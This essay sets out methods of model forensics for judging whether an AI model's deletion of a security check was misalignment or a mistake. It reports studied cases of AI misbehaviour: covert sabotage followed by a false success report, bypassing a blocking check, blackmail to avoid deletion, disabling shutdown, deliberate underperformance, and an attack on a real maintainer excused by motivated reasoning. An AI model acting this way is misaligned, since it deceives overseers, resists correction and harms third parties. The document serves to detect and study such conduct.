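If nobody planted anything and S3 deleted the check without outside help, the deletion could be misalignment or a mistake. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which is about investigating models, calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it. The distinction does not depend on the size of the harm.

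The two explanations call for different repairs. If S3 thought the check was useless, requiring a person to approve every deletion of a check would probably prevent a repeat. If S3 knew that the company wanted the check, the same model may find a way around that rule, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

One simulated case illustrates good evidence of knowledge. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment they might object to. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from old messages that it had already objected and that the decision was final. It secretly changed the experiment to have no effect, reported success, and admitted the change only after the project lead asked pointed questions. It had written in its reasoning that the key was "to intervene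 subtly".

Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly in one of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. But the transcript contains a known instruction, a deliberate breach and an attempt to hide it, all of which are missing from the eight patches.

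Most transcripts are less clear. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI misbehaviour from public sources, has its classifier label ambiguous cases as ordinary error. This default is sensible, but the paper adds that it may become less reliable. As models get better at understanding complex tasks, their deletions become harder to explain as misunderstandings.

### Testing explanations by changing the situation

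Researchers have started to call this kind of investigation *model forensics*. The paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination*, sets out a two-step protocol. The investigator first reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and lists possible explanations. She then changes the task or its surroundings, runs the model again and compares the results with what each explanation predicted. Nobody can look up the true reason for an action, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments. It tries the method on six tasks in which models behave in worrying ways.

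In one of these tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, has to add an automatic type checker to a code library and commit a small file. The library contains many type errors, so the checker blocks the commit. The model can either fix all the errors or break its instructions by getting around the block. It got around the block in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

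The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort. It got around the block less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which is consistent with avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outside observer, but it never did.

The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew its user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, knowing that a narrow review would hide the workaround. A model trying to hide its workarounds should choose the narrow review more often after using one than after honest work. The researchers never saw this pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model may have suspected a test, failed to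 understand the choice, or been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

Finding no cover-up is therefore weak evidence of innocence. If 30% of misaligned models would have hidden their work given the chance, and no honest ones would, the likelihood ratio for finding no cover-up is 0.7. That would lower an 8% chance of misalignment to about 6%.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also lists ten cases from the research literature where alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one experiment, by Hopman and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it in 86% of runs. One line of its instructions told it to think about how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction explains most of the blackmail, but 18% is still high for a model without that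 prompting.

In another case on the list, models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in a maths test because it often read a note about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

The ten cases in the post were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Several suggest that a clear explanation is a useful test, because it should stop the behaviour if the model misunderstood.

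### When an explanation makes no difference

Clear information had much less effect in a later investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person not involved in the exercise. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have thought they were simulated.

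Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. In long sessions, a summary periodically replaces the older part of the model's context. The team took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 statements that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack was allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

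When asked, with about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When it carried on with the task instead of answering a question, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The team then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

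The correct information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't fit these results. Cold calculation doesn't fit them well either, because only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, included any reasoning about harm to real people.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A real person who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it was about as likely to be there whether he was real or simulated. Every clearly invalid reason the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

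The case falls between misalignment and mistake because Mythos 5 "knew" the right answer in the sense that it could give it when asked, but it may not have considered that answer while it was working. The same distinction weakens one step in the Kimi investigation. Kimi's correct advice about the type errors shows that it could work out what its user wanted, but doesn't show that it had this in mind when it got around the block.

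### Replaying sessions S1, S2 and S3

The company can run a similar test on the sessions that produced the setup patches. It reruns each session on an isolated machine with the same ticket, files and instructions, but makes one change so that the patch could never help leak a record. The change has to appear in something the model reads as it works, or it can't affect the model's decisions.

| Session | Patch | Change that makes the later use impossible |
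|---|---|---|
| S1 | P2, the scheduler | The scheduler runs on a machine that can't reach any customer records |
| S2 | P4, the export destination | A network gateway that no patch can alter blocks every outside address |
| S3 | P5, the deleted check | A second check, in code that the model can't edit, rejects the same addresses |

The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens when the later use is impossible | What else should stop the patch |
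|---|---|---|
| The model was preparing a leak | The patch becomes rarer, or the session looks for another route | Nothing that merely explains the company's wishes |
| The ticket asked for the patch | No change | A different ticket |
| The model misunderstood | No change, or more deletions in S3 | A note that explains what the code is for |
| Somebody planted instructions | No change | Removing the planted text |
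| The model was avoiding work | No change | Making the alternative easier, for example by repairing a failing test of the check |

S3 gives the sharpest test. The second check makes the first redundant, so an honest session has more reason to delete the first check, while a session preparing a leak has less. If the model deletes the first check in 30 of 50 unchanged replays and in 28 of 50 replays with the second check in place, the difference is well within chance. A drop to 8 of 50 would be hard to explain unless the model was planning a leak.

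Before running the test, the company should write down how likely a large fall is under each explanation. Suppose it settles on 60% if there was a plan and 5% if there wasn't. A large fall would then raise the chance of a plan from the 8% for overlapping patches to about 49%, while the absence of a large fall would lower it to about 3%. Even a large fall wouldn't settle whether there was a plan, so the company would need a second test with different weaknesses.

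The 60% should be based at least partly on evidence. The company can instruct a model to prepare a leak in an isolated copy of the code, run the same test on it, and see how often the fall appears. If the test misses a plan that the company planted, its failure to find one in S3 is little evidence that none exists. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a harder version, in which two models take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake, and a good investigation should incriminate only the first.

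The test can miss some kinds of misalignment. A model that weakens checks wherever it can, without aiming for a particular leak, might delete this one whether or not a second check exists. If S3 deletes the check in only one of the 50 unchanged replays, the original deletion may have been a rare slip, or it may have depended on something the company failed to reproduce.

### Ways a replay can go wrong

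Both investigations relied on what the models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its decision. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models don't admit to when asked. If S3's model denies that it had a plan, the denial should hardly change the company's estimate of how likely it is that the model had one.

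A model may also realise that it is being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid if they could hurt someone. If it thinks somebody is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it noticed the simulation too often. In their separate test of 100 simulated hacking exercises, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

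A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always explain its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. An ordinary coding task like S3's should raise less suspicion than a hacking exercise, although a second, identical check might look odd.

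Often the company can't rebuild the original situation, which requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were when the session began. S3 may also have used a website or outside service that has changed since March. A language model can imitate the original service, as in the replay of the Mythos incident, but the imitation may differ in the detail that mattered.

Investigators may also lack full access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators who have the weights and training data, those who have only logs and instructions, and those who see only inputs and outputs. A company that rents its model is usually in the second group. It can run S3 again but can't check whether something in the training data taught the model to delete checks. A provider may also change a model without announcing it, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no established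 way yet exists to prove which version gave an answer.

If the provider has locked the model away, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, the company can only read the records or test a different version, and the test results would apply only to that version. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

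An investigator who tries enough variations can also make an honest model look guilty. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that this might be possible with any model. If 20 independent variations each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The company should choose its variations in advance, report all of them, and run the same ones on a model it has no reason to suspect.

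Even a single variation can mislead. Removing one cause may seem to have no effect because another is enough by itself, as with P7 and P8. A variation can also change something the investigator didn't mean to change. For example, if the note about the second check is the only well-written documentation in the codebase, the session may become more careful for that reason alone.

### Session, version and family

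A finding about S3 doesn't automatically apply to everything with the same name. The company needs different evidence for each wider claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| S3 knowingly acted against the company | S3's transcript shows that it knew what the check was for and hid this from the reviewer | Whether S1 and S2 had the same aim |
| The February version tends to do this | The same behaviour in many replays, and in other tasks with other instructions | Whether the September version does it too |
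| The whole model family tends to do this | The same result in several versions | Why it happens, and whether the next version will do it |

To support a claim about the model version, the company has to vary the system prompt as well as the task. If S3's behaviour disappears under a different system prompt, the deployment may be at fault rather than the weights.

Results can differ greatly between versions of a model. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's newer models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the team couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in more than half of its runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did in 20 runs. Twenty clean runs are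 not much reassurance, because a model that misbehaves 14% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing them.

The same caution applies to P8. The September version wrote it, so even proof that the February version had prepared the leak would not show that S5 meant to start one. S5 may have entered a wrong address, or a person may have given it that address.

### Acting on an uncertain answer

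The company can take precautions before it has proved that the model is misaligned. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of misalignment. Suppose a misaligned model would eventually cost the company $6 million. Withdrawing the model would prevent the whole loss but cost $600,000, so it is worth doing if the chance of misalignment is above 10%. Keeping the model away from code that handles customer records might prevent half the loss and cost $30,000, so it is worth doing if the chance is above 1%.

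At 8%, the company should restrict the model but keep using it elsewhere. At 39%, it should withdraw the model. The estimates behind these percentages are rough, so the company should lean towards caution near a threshold, particularly if it can undo the precaution later.

A false public claim that the model planned the leak does harm. Customers may abandon a sound model, and the company may stop looking for the system prompt or planted page that caused the leak. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a pattern of sensational claims makes people less likely to believe a true one. Missing a real case is also harmful, because other companies may be running the same weights, and a capable model with bad aims will probably choose actions that it can pass off as mistakes.

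Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *F* the harm from making it if it is false, and *M* the harm from withholding it if it is true. Making the claim is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false claim would do three times as much harm as silence about a true one, the company should be more than 75% sure before making the claim. It can keep *M* small by publishing the facts without the accusation, because other users of the model can then check their own settings files and deleted checks, whatever the model's motive was. At 8%, or even 49%, the company should report the leak, the four patches and the results of every replay, and say that it doesn't know whether the model intended the harm.
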